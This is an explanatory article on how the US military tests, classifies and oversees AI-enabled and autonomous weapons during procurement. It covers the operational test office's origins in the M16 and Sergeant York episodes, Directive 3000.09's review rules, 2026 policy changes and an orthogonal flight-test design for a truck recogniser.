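# Restricted testing and oversight of AI in defence and aerospace procurement

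## Why military and aerospace AI is tested under restriction

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer uncrewed aircraft and boats, and draft plans for commanders. Before such a system enters service, the buyer has to learn whether it works, how it fails and what an enemy could do to it. Much of this testing takes place out of public view, on closed ranges and secret networks. Most of the public record comes from the United States. Since late 2025, the US government has also called its Department of Defense (the Pentagon) the Department of War.

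People often confuse restricted testing, classified evaluation and oversight. Restricted testing limits where a test takes place and who takes part, for example by using a closed range, a block of airspace that other aircraft must avoid, or a short list of testers. It need not involve any secrets. Classified evaluation keeps information secret, such as the test data, the description of the enemy's radar or the results, even when the test is only a computer running in an office. Oversight gives someone outside the programme the power to see the evidence and then object or refuse.

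A weapon programme can be secret without involving exotic technology or close oversight. The U.S. Army kept its *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) Confidential until 1984, although it dealt with the infantry rifle that soldiers were carrying in Vietnam. Secrecy left little room for oversight of the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. To keep competing firms' information from leaking, the Army limited its contact with them to reading their reports and holding a two-day design review each quarter, and few other officials could monitor the work. *Sergeant York* (1986), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, traced part of the programme's misplaced optimism to that arrangement.

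### What the restrictions are for

The most obvious reason to test military AI on an empty range is that it can hurt people. Military accidents kill several people every year even with trained operators at the controls, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams. An autonomous system removes the operator, the last person who might have caught an error. Responsibility for safety then moves to the designer and the tester, who often have to run the machine before anyone fully understands its hazards. They can't prove that it has no hazards, however many tests they run without an accident, although a single accident is enough to show that one exists. Distance and fences protect people but make the tests somewhat less realistic. Safety limits were one reason why the Sergeant York's early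 trials bore so little resemblance to a battlefield.

Secrecy is meant to keep enemies from learning a system's weak points. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that small, clever changes to the input can deceive a machine-learning component, that opponents can jam or fake the data links on which autonomous systems depend, and that there may be no human nearby to notice a problem. Publishing a sensor's range or the conditions in which a target recogniser fails would therefore help an enemy defeat the system. Realistic tests also draw on intelligence about foreign equipment, and the results can reveal how much the intelligence services know. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York that year, he suggested that its guns had never had the range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles. That judgement required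 good information about the helicopters.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress who criticized Pentagon secrecy accepted that some test findings have to stay classified. They objected to the removal of public test reports because those reports had contained no classified material.

War also brings legal duties. The law of armed conflict obliges commanders to direct attacks at military targets and spare civilians, which they can hardly do with a weapon whose behaviour nobody has characterised. A 2023 political declaration, which 58 countries had endorsed by the time of the guidebook, commits them to keep military AI within international law and a responsible chain of command, and to test it rigorously for well-defined uses. Russia, China and India have not endorsed it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires extra approval for certain autonomous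 weapons. These duties are a reason to test and keep records, but they do not support secrecy and, if anything, favour outside scrutiny.

A defence ministry often pays for development and then for production before a finished product exists, so the officials who approved the spending have an incentive to judge the result favourably. The Army planned to buy 614 Sergeant Yorks for $4.04 billion. When Weinberger stopped the programme, the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion for 65 of them by TIME's count, though GAO puts the number delivered at 64.

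### Developmental and operational testing

Military testers use developmental testing to check whether a system meets its specification and, at a different time, operational testing to check whether ordinary troops can use it to do the job. Asman (1983), in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, distinguished the two by who does the testing and where: engineers and technicians measure a weapon against technical specifications in laboratory conditions, while regular servicemen take it into the field to learn how it performs, what maintenance it needs and what tactics have to change.

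In a developmental test of a drone that recognises vehicles, engineers might measure the share of trucks it labels correctly at a given height and in a given light. In an operational test, an ordinary crew flies the drone on a mission with smoke, decoys and jamming, and the testers check whether the crew found the enemy column. A drone that easily passes the developmental test can still be useless in the operational one.

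The developer, the programme office and government test teams run most developmental tests, using them to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Under Pentagon policy, this work begins while officials are still writing the requirements, though the Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that this early involvement has often been minimal for traditional systems. The armed services' own test agencies run operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office from here on) oversees them. It approves plans for major programmes, monitors the tests and reports to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The same statute makes the Director independent of the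 officials who buy and develop weapons, and limits the office's role in developmental testing to giving advice. POGO's *Fact Sheet*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says the office also oversees developmental testing, but the statute does not support that.

Both kinds of test take place between the contract award and full use. Design and developmental testing come first, followed by low-rate initial production, a small first run that supplies test articles and gets the factory running. Section 4171 of Title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and Congress has received the Director's report. The contractor's employees may help run the test only in jobs they would also do in combat, and a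 computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing. In December 2025 Congress gave some programmes, including new software programmes, a way to avoid this restriction on production.

### The M16, the Sergeant York and the law of 1983

The American system of independent operational testing grew out of scandals over weapons without AI. The M16 rifle did exceptionally well in its first trial against the heavier M14, according to the U.S. Army panel. In 1964 the Army learned that Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder to the rifle's specification, and another company supplied most of the ammunition with a different powder. TIME's *Defense* explained in 1967 that the new powder raised the rate of automatic fire from about 850 to 1,000 shots a minute and left a residue that clogged the faster-moving parts. Rifles jammed in Vietnam, where much of the fighting was at close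 range. After repeated denials, the Pentagon admitted the fault and ordered modifications to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. With a new buffer to slow the mechanism, the rifle jammed about once in 4,000 shots, well within the Army's limit of one in 1,001.

A House subcommittee investigated the same year. In its report, quoted in *The AR-15 … the M-16*, it said that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". Soldiers had gone to war with a different combination of rifle and powder from the one that passed the first trial.

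Reform came slowly. Defense AT&L (2014) recounts that a presidential panel reviewed weapons buying in 1970, and that Deputy Secretary David Packard then set up the Pentagon's first office for all test matters. But by 1983 the test director reported to the under secretary who was also in charge of developing weapons. Asman quotes a congressional staffer who compared the Pentagon to students who "not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well".

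The Sergeant York was by then in production. The Army had started the programme in 1977, aiming to field the gun in six and a half years, about half the usual time. It told two competing firms to build the gun from proven parts, including an existing tank chassis, and gave them wide freedom over the design. It set 12 firm requirements and let the firms trade away any of 43 others to save money. Ford Aerospace, the eventual winner, dropped night vision. Both prototypes showed many shortcomings in trials in 1980. The Army still went ahead with production in May 1982, partly because the contract offered fixed prices for only a limited time. GAO had urged caution in 1980 and did so again in January 1983.

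The decisive tests took place in 1985. In the developmental test the gun met 141 of its 163 specifications, although Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant. The operational test that followed was the first to try the gun in conditions resembling a real battle. The Army concluded that the gun had done significantly better than the weapon it was to replace, but the new operational test office found that it was ineffective in air defence, broke down too often, and was only marginally better than what the Army already had. Weinberger accepted the office's conclusion and cancelled the programme. The contractor's warranty did not help, because it covered the specifications and not performance in combat. The short cut also did not save as much time as planned. The Army expected to field the gun in 1987, ten years after the start, which was only somewhat quicker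 than the 12-year average of seven other large Army programmes.

Most accounts, including the Warren letter and POGO's, attribute the creation of the office to problems with the M16 and the Sergeant York. That is fair, but the Sergeant York's worst results came two years after Congress acted. The Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5 on 14 July 1983, on an amendment by David Pryor (Voteview, 1983), and the bill became law that September. At that point the gun was already in production on the basis of very little realistic testing. The final verdict on it became an early demonstration of what the office could do.

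The proposal for an independent testing office had opponents. Aviation Week (1983) called it "A Bad Idea for Testing" and said the Senate leadership had agreed to it as a compromise, partly to protect funding for the MX missile. Others feared another layer of bureaucracy. Asman answered that the office would delay only weapons that do not work. That is not quite right, because good weapons must wait for their tests too. A better defence is that delaying good weapons does less harm than bad weapons would. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, made that case when a House committee tried to abolish the office. He cited former Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's view that independent testing had "saved more lives" in the 1991 Gulf War than perhaps any other single initiative, but offered no figures for it. Congress also widened the office's role. After unrealistic survivability tests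 of the Bradley armoured vehicle, it added live-fire testing to the law in 1986, and in 1994 it merged that work with operational testing.

### What a learned system changes

All of this assumed a machine that does not change after it is tested. Conventional software mostly fits that assumption. If a missile must not arm within 200 metres of its launcher, a programmer writes that rule, an engineer can point to the line of code, and a tester can test it at 199 and 201 metres.

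A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit. Those numbers contain no explicit definition of a tank, so a tester who has tried the system on tanks in sun and rain cannot check a rule to predict how it will handle a tank under snow. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the result as unknown performance in untested scenarios.

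The specification also gets weaker. The guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool and avoid everything else. If they write "the arm shall not contact objects", they forbid it to grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, they will leave something out. If they remove whatever they cannot test, the designer has no guidance. The Sergeant York's testers at least had 163 specifications to check, but even those left out what mattered in battle.

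Traditional purchasing rules treat a system as finished at delivery, but developers may revise an AI system weekly or even daily, and retraining can alter behaviour they did not mean to change. The change to the M16's powder was of this kind, but it happened only once. Directive 3000.09 therefore calls for retesting an autonomous weapon after changes, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded.

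Autonomy is separate from learning. A system is autonomous if people have delegated a task to it, even if it follows hand-written rules, while a learned model may only advise a human. Keeping a human in charge is sometimes a remedy for unpredictable software, but in missile defence an operator may have too little time to judge an incoming threat and may simply trust the machine or refuse to. Testers therefore have to try the system with the human, without the human, and as control passes between them.

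### The order of steps

For a traditional weapon the stages follow one another. For autonomous systems the Pentagon now wants them to overlap, so that testers learn something from every version and can keep pace with the developers without lowering their standard of proof. The order in which a programme first meets them is still roughly this:

1. The armed service states what it needs and chooses an acquisition pathway, one of several sets of purchasing rules with their own documents and deadlines. Certain autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development begins.
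2. The programme office and its testers write a test strategy and work out how many trials they need.
3. The developer and government teams run developmental tests, in simulation and laboratories at first and later on closed ranges.
4. If the system flies, airworthiness officials decide whether its software is safe enough for flight.
5. Security officials decide whether to grant an authority to operate, the approval that software needs before it may run on a government network. Evaluation on classified data depends on access to such networks.
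6. Ordinary military users try the system in operational tests, and for programmes under its oversight the operational test office reports on the results.
7. Officials decide whether to field the system or to order it in quantity, after another senior review for those autonomous weapons that need one. Later updates send parts of the system back for testing.

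## Working out which approvals a system needs

A programme office first classifies the system it wants to buy in two ways. It chooses an acquisition pathway, which determines most of the required tests. It also decides whether the system is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, in which case the system may need the senior review. The two decisions are independent, so a cheap drone on a fast pathway can need the senior review while a warship that costs billions of dollars does not.

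### The acquisition pathways

The Pentagon's traditional purchasing rules suited ships and aircraft that took a decade or more to build. Congress created quicker alternatives in 2015 and 2019, and since 2020 the Pentagon has sorted its purchases into six pathways. Two are for business systems and services, and the other four can be used for weapons or military software.

| Pathway | Typical purchase | Deadline | Testing |
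|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Ship, aircraft, large missile programme | No general limit; officials decide at set milestones | Full master plan, developmental tests, then operational tests before full production of major systems |
| Middle tier | Prototype, or a product that is nearly ready | Usable prototype within five years, or production begun within six months and fielding finished within five years | Shorter test strategy and a demonstration in an operational setting |
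| Software | Applications, or software inside a weapon | First usable version within a year of funding, then at least one a year | Automated tests during development, with users trying successive versions |
| Urgent need | Answer to a threat that troops already face | Under two years | Quick checks of safety and main functions, often with more assessment after deployment |

Only the major capability pathway resembles the sequence Congress had in mind when it created the operational test office in 1983. The middle tier is meant for programmes whose technology is mostly developed, so they can learn what they need from a demonstration. But a demonstration may show only that a system can do its job under favourable conditions, and an operational test should establish much more than that. Some programmes have used the middle tier to avoid the harder operational test.

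The software pathway suits AI better than the others because it is designed for products that keep changing. Testers examine each version as it arrives and automate whatever they can. But automated tests catch only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for, and a learned system can fail in ways that nobody anticipated. On the urgent pathway, officials weigh a weapon's known faults against the danger of leaving troops without it, and may field it with some of them unfixed.

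One system can use several pathways. A service might buy an uncrewed aircraft through the major capability pathway and its autonomy software through the software pathway. The software would change many times while the airframe was still in development, and testers would learn little about how the two work together by testing either one alone.

Weapons with autonomous functions must, at least on paper, undergo rigorous developmental and operational testing whatever their acquisition pathway. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, requires this whether or not the operational test office oversees the programme. A service can't avoid the rules by calling the weapon a prototype, because "fielding" includes any prototype that troops put to operational use, though not use in exercises or experiments. The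 directive sets no number of trials and no pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence", and the pathway largely determines how much time a programme has to reach it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not mention AI. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, it depends on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. An old radar-guided gun can meet it, while a drone that uses a large neural network only to steer does not. The first version of the directive, in 2012, used the phrase "human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 version dropped "human", but this changes little because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

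A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and home in on the selected targets. A specific group must be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model has been given a class of target, and it selects the individual targets itself.

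An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service contrasts such weapons with fully autonomous ones, but in the directive's glossary they are a kind of autonomous weapon. That makes a practical difference, because an operator with a stop button does not by itself free a weapon from the senior review. The weapon must also fall under one of four exemptions:

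- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply force that is neither lethal nor kinetic, which would include some kinds of jamming.

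In the last three cases, the weapon may engage only materiel (equipment, not people). The directive also does not apply at all to some things, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that is not a weapon system.

A crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles is the simplest case to classify. Once the crew turns on the automatic mode, the ship's defences choose and fire at missiles without another command, so they are autonomous. The crew can stop them, which makes them operator-supervised. They target equipment, and they protect a platform with people aboard from an attack that may leave only seconds to react. The Navy therefore needs no senior review, though it still has to test the system, have lawyers review it and record why the exemption applies. If the Navy removed the crew, the ship would instead fall under the exemption for uncrewed vessels, which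 the 2012 version lacked. If the Navy let the same ship hunt enemy vessels over the horizon and attack them without an operator choosing the targets, no exemption would apply.

A loitering munition is harder to classify, because the same airframe can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. It is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it has a target. If the operator watches its video and marks one truck, and the munition dives on that truck, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its homing software. If the operator instead draws a box on a map and tells the munition to attack any tank of a certain model inside it, the weapon is autonomous. A button to call off the attack doesn't exempt the munition, because it is not defending anything. If the manufacturer sells both modes in one product, the service has to seek approval because of the autonomous mode.

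Sometimes a weapon's classification depends on how soldiers use it. An operator may see a column of tanks and launch a munition whose seeker switches on only when it arrives overhead. The directive treats this munition as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximise the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen column. The same munition would be acting as an autonomous weapon if soldiers sent it to an area where they had seen no targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons are semi-autonomous by doctrine alone. Reading the code can't settle such a case, so a tester has to test the procedure too. For example, the procedure has to account for the munition's flight time, because a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour will move five kilometres during a ten-minute flight, and something else may be in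 its place.

The armed service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement about whether it needs approval. The service submits systems that do, and must document its reasons when it decides that one is exempt. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks. This means the officials with the strongest interest in avoiding the review decide whether to enter it. However, under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

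### The senior review

A weapon that needs the review must pass it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. Two of them are always the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third approver is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

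Before approving development, the officials verify that the weapon's design lets commanders exercise judgement over the use of force and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commanders intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the engagement or get more input from an operator. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a realistic test plan exists and that lawyers have finished a preliminary review.

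By the time of fielding, the officials need test results that show how reliable and effective the weapon is under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Operators need a control interface they can readily understand and training that covers the system's limits. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the incoming data that could cause failures. The programme must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour that appears later.

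A modified weapon needs a new senior review before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how much change is substantial. If developers retrain a system every week, a narrowly worded first approval would bring the programme back for review repeatedly, while a broad one could cover behaviour that nobody had tested.

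In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklists. It does not mention the separate requirements to test the weapon, design it for human judgement and review its legality, so those appear to remain in force. However, an urgent programme could meet them with much less evidence.

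### The legal review

Every new weapon needs a legal review, whether or not it is autonomous. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's own policy has required legal reviews since 1974.

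The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* sets out three main questions for American reviewers: whether a specific rule prohibits the kind of weapon under review, as treaties prohibit poison gas; whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury; and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military target.

A lawyer can judge from a description and some ballistic data whether a rifle has indiscriminate effects. For a learned target recogniser, that judgement depends partly on error rates, which may be acceptable for tanks in open desert but not for trucks in a town. The lawyer therefore relies on the testers, and a favourable opinion is of little use outside the conditions they tested. The directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding, and it extends this duty to modifications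 and to semi-autonomous weapons. The commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

### No ban, and no general "human in the loop" rule

US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also does not require a "human in the loop", a person who chooses each target. News reports often get these points wrong. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that it was not a major change.

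The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not necessarily manual control of it. It quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a defined area for one hour, and understands what it will attack there, could meet the standard without seeing the target.

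This flexibility is open to criticism, since it is hard to name a weapon that would certainly fail under the directive. The limits on time and area give testers something definite to measure, but the directive sets no minimum level of human involvement. For nuclear weapons, however, the Pentagon promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the President's decisions to begin or end their use.

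Some critics have made the opposite mistake and suggested that the requirement for human judgement had been removed, although it was still in the directive. In early March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" it. Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service described the requirement as current policy. The memo did press for faster adoption of AI, and it may have changed which rules officials take most seriously.

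Allies describe human oversight in different terms, though the differences may be smaller than they seem. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that British rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states backed the stronger-sounding phrase "meaningful human control" at United Nations talks. British doctrine also uses that phrase, but says such control comes through "context-appropriate human involvement", which reintroduces the flexible word "appropriate".

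### How often anyone has used the review

The public record contains almost nothing on this. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. Another possibility is that the services designed or described their weapons to stay below the threshold, since a programme avoids two reviews by the Pentagon's leadership if an operator approves each target.

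Officials later became less forthcoming. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the process, declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

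Congress is entitled to more information than the public. A law for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons. The following year's law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell how long a senior review takes or how many programmes have waited for one. This weakens both the claim that the review seriously holds back autonomous weapons and the claim that it is a serious safeguard.

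### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It replaces a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the use of AI. Its four themes are adopting AI faster, adapting commercial technology, ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable, and maintaining accountability through the chain of command. Besides its provisions on testing and AI vendors, it gives the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and orders a review of the directive every year after that.

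The order gives little detail about what should change. The update must take account of rapid progress in AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", so it neither protects that requirement nor directs the Pentagon to drop it. It also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may never become public.

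The law firm Crowell & Moring said in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

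The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua based on the Washington Post. The revision's changes are therefore not publicly known, and the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have issued a version without releasing it. If so, it should have told the defence committees, because a 2023 law requires it to notify them of any change to the directive, and explain it, within 30 days.

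According to the same report, American and Russian diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva in September pushed to delete language that would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, and humans to review targets identified by an AI system. Several provisions in the 2023 directive resemble that language. This is only weak evidence about the direction of the new text, because a government can refuse to accept a rule internationally and still keep it at home.

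A yearly review will also affect programmes unrelated to this dispute. More than ten years passed between the directive's first two versions. A weapon that spends five years in development could now fall under five versions of the rules, and a service that classified it correctly at the start may have to classify it again.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

A system is hardest to classify when it includes no new weapon. Suppose an army buys software that collects reports from drones, ranks the possible targets and proposes which of the army's existing guns should fire at each one. An artillery officer approves each pairing.

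The army could argue that the software is not a weapon system and so falls outside the directive. It could equally treat the software and the guns as one system, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment and personnel. Under the directive's glossary, that system would be semi-autonomous, since its software may suggest targets, rank them and time the shot as long as an operator decides which to engage. The software does not need the senior review on either reading, but on the broader one the directive's testing and legal duties apply to the whole combination. If the officer then lets the software send its fire orders directly to automated guns, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon, even if the guns are unaltered, because it selects and engages targets by itself.

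In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons and changes to regulation, doctrine and training. Their approach is attractive because it covers how targets are chosen, which tests of the drone would not. A drone with no autonomy can strike the wrong building because software put that building at the top of a list, and an officer who approves dozens of recommendations an hour may add very little judgement.

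Tan prefers to update the existing definitions and keep their structure, and there are good practical reasons for this caution. Targeting software shares data and code with maps, intelligence databases and logistics tools, and a broad definition could subject all of these to rules meant for weapons. It could also require three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to consider software that changes every week. The existing definition already covers the most worrying case, in which no person chooses the target, as long as officials look at the whole chain rather than each component separately.

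The two positions differ mainly over that proviso. The current text handles a fully automatic chain well enough, but it handles poorly a chain in which a person approves every target and relies on software to identify it. Calling the software a weapon would bring such a chain under the directive's testing rules, but the senior review would still not apply, because the operator formally makes the choice. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* makes the related complaint that better definitions won't solve the problem, and argues that the Pentagon should build human control into the systems themselves.

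Congress is considering legislation that would avoid this argument. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate defence bill that would define human judgement and write the senior review into law, while the House version contains less. Bill text from Senator Coons's office (2026) would have the Pentagon sort both autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgement needed to limit the risk to its own personnel and to civilians. The artillery software would then need a category whether or not anyone called it a weapon, and testers would have to measure how often the officer notices a wrong recommendation.

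## Planning and running the tests

Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, but each programme must work out which trials would provide it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters.

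Test teams narrow the scope of testing by writing down what the system is for and where troops will use it. They then test the model alone, inside the system, with operators, and finally in realistic operations against a simulated enemy.

### Which rules are in force

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The operational test office issued it in December 2024. It applies to every acquisition pathway, including programmes under special access controls, the tightest form of secrecy. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it, with no changes recorded. A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February and covers developmental testing against cyber attack.

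Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The office meant to add both once test procedures had matured. The manual therefore excludes a language model that drafts plans for a headquarters, and software that learned to fly a drone through trial and error in a simulator. Such systems must still be tested, but their testers have to devise much of the method themselves. The AI guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

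The guidebooks are advice. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems states that it is not a directive. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems came out in February 2025, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed it in June 2026.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wrote four further documents. CDAO (2024) announced them as frameworks for testing models, their integration into systems, how people work with those systems, and performance in operations. They set out what test teams should consider but are not binding. The office's website still linked to all four in July 2026.

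In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon promised that existing programmes would continue and moved public resources to a new site, but its announcement did not mention the frameworks (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the new site named only the office's two most senior officials. The renaming changes no regulation, and a test team can keep using the frameworks. The team may find it harder to learn who is now responsible for them, although Manual 5000.101 assigns guidance on AI testing methods to the head of the office.

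### Stating the mission

If an army wants software that finds enemy trucks in a drone's video and proposes them to an operator as targets, it has to specify which trucks, from how far away and in what light, how many misses and false alarms it will accept, and what the operator does with each proposal. A requirement that the software "recognises trucks" is too vague to test. The AI guidebook recommends that testers be present when officials write the requirements, so they can check that each one is testable in principle and that the tests would be affordable.

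The results go into a test and evaluation master plan, or a shorter test strategy on the faster pathways. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the plan names the people responsible, lists the certifications the system needs and sets an event-driven schedule, in which each trial begins when the system is ready for it. For AI, the Department of Defense manual adds several documents. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance. A data card records where the data came from and how people labelled them. The plan must also explain how the team will build its test data, and which later changes to the design or the surroundings may require new tests. An assessment of mission risk determines how much testing the system gets.

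The operational test office must approve the test plan for any programme on its oversight list. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental part of the plan for the largest programmes and only advises on it for other programmes. A plan should be rejected if it includes a requirement but no trial that could show the system failing to meet it, or if it omits conditions that troops are bound to face.

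### Nine flights instead of 81

Light, range, camouflage and weather affect the truck recogniser most. Testing these four conditions at three levels each would take 81 combinations. Each combination needs a drone, a crew, some trucks and the right weather, so the team may be able to test only a few. The team can use an orthogonal design to choose nine combinations in which every level of each condition appears exactly once with every level of every other condition.

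| Flight | Light | Range | Camouflage | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | 1 km | None | Clear |
| 2 | Day | 3 km | Paint | Rain |
| 3 | Day | 5 km | Netting | Haze |
| 4 | Dusk | 1 km | Paint | Haze |
| 5 | Dusk | 3 km | Netting | Clear |
| 6 | Dusk | 5 km | None | Rain |
| 7 | Night | 1 km | Netting | Rain |
| 8 | Night | 3 km | None | Haze |
| 9 | Night | 5 km | Paint | Clear |

Simple arithmetic produces the table. Each condition's levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, in the order day, dusk, night for light; 1, 3, 5 km for range; none, paint, netting for camouflage; and clear, haze, rain for weather. The nine flights take each pairing of light and range once. The camouflage number is the light number plus the range number, and the weather number is the light number plus twice the range number. If a sum is 3 or more, 3 is subtracted until it is below 3. Any two of a flight's four numbers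 then determine the other two, so no pair of levels occurs in two flights. The four conditions form six pairs, each with nine pairs of levels, for a total of 54. Each flight covers six pairs of levels that no other flight covers, so the nine flights cover all 54.

The nine flights cover only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three levels, leaving 72 untested. No flight combines night, 5 km and netting, for example, so a recogniser that fails only when all three occur together would pass. Covering every set of three would take 27 flights.

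The design can also point to the wrong cause. Suppose the recogniser finds 90% of trucks in all conditions except at night under netting, where it finds none. Only flight 7 combines the two. The average is 60% over both the three night flights and the three flights with netting, which correctly suggests trouble with both conditions. But the average is also 60% in rain and 60% at 1 km, compared with 90% at the longer distances. An analyst might conclude that the software gets worse at close range, although distance makes no difference across all 81 combinations. Nine results are just enough to estimate an overall average and the separate effects of four conditions. They are too few to also detect conditions acting together or to tell a real effect from chance.

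The team repeats flight 7 four more times, changing one condition each time, to find out which conditions the failure depends on. The failure disappears when they fly by day or remove the netting, and persists when they change the range or wait for the rain to stop.

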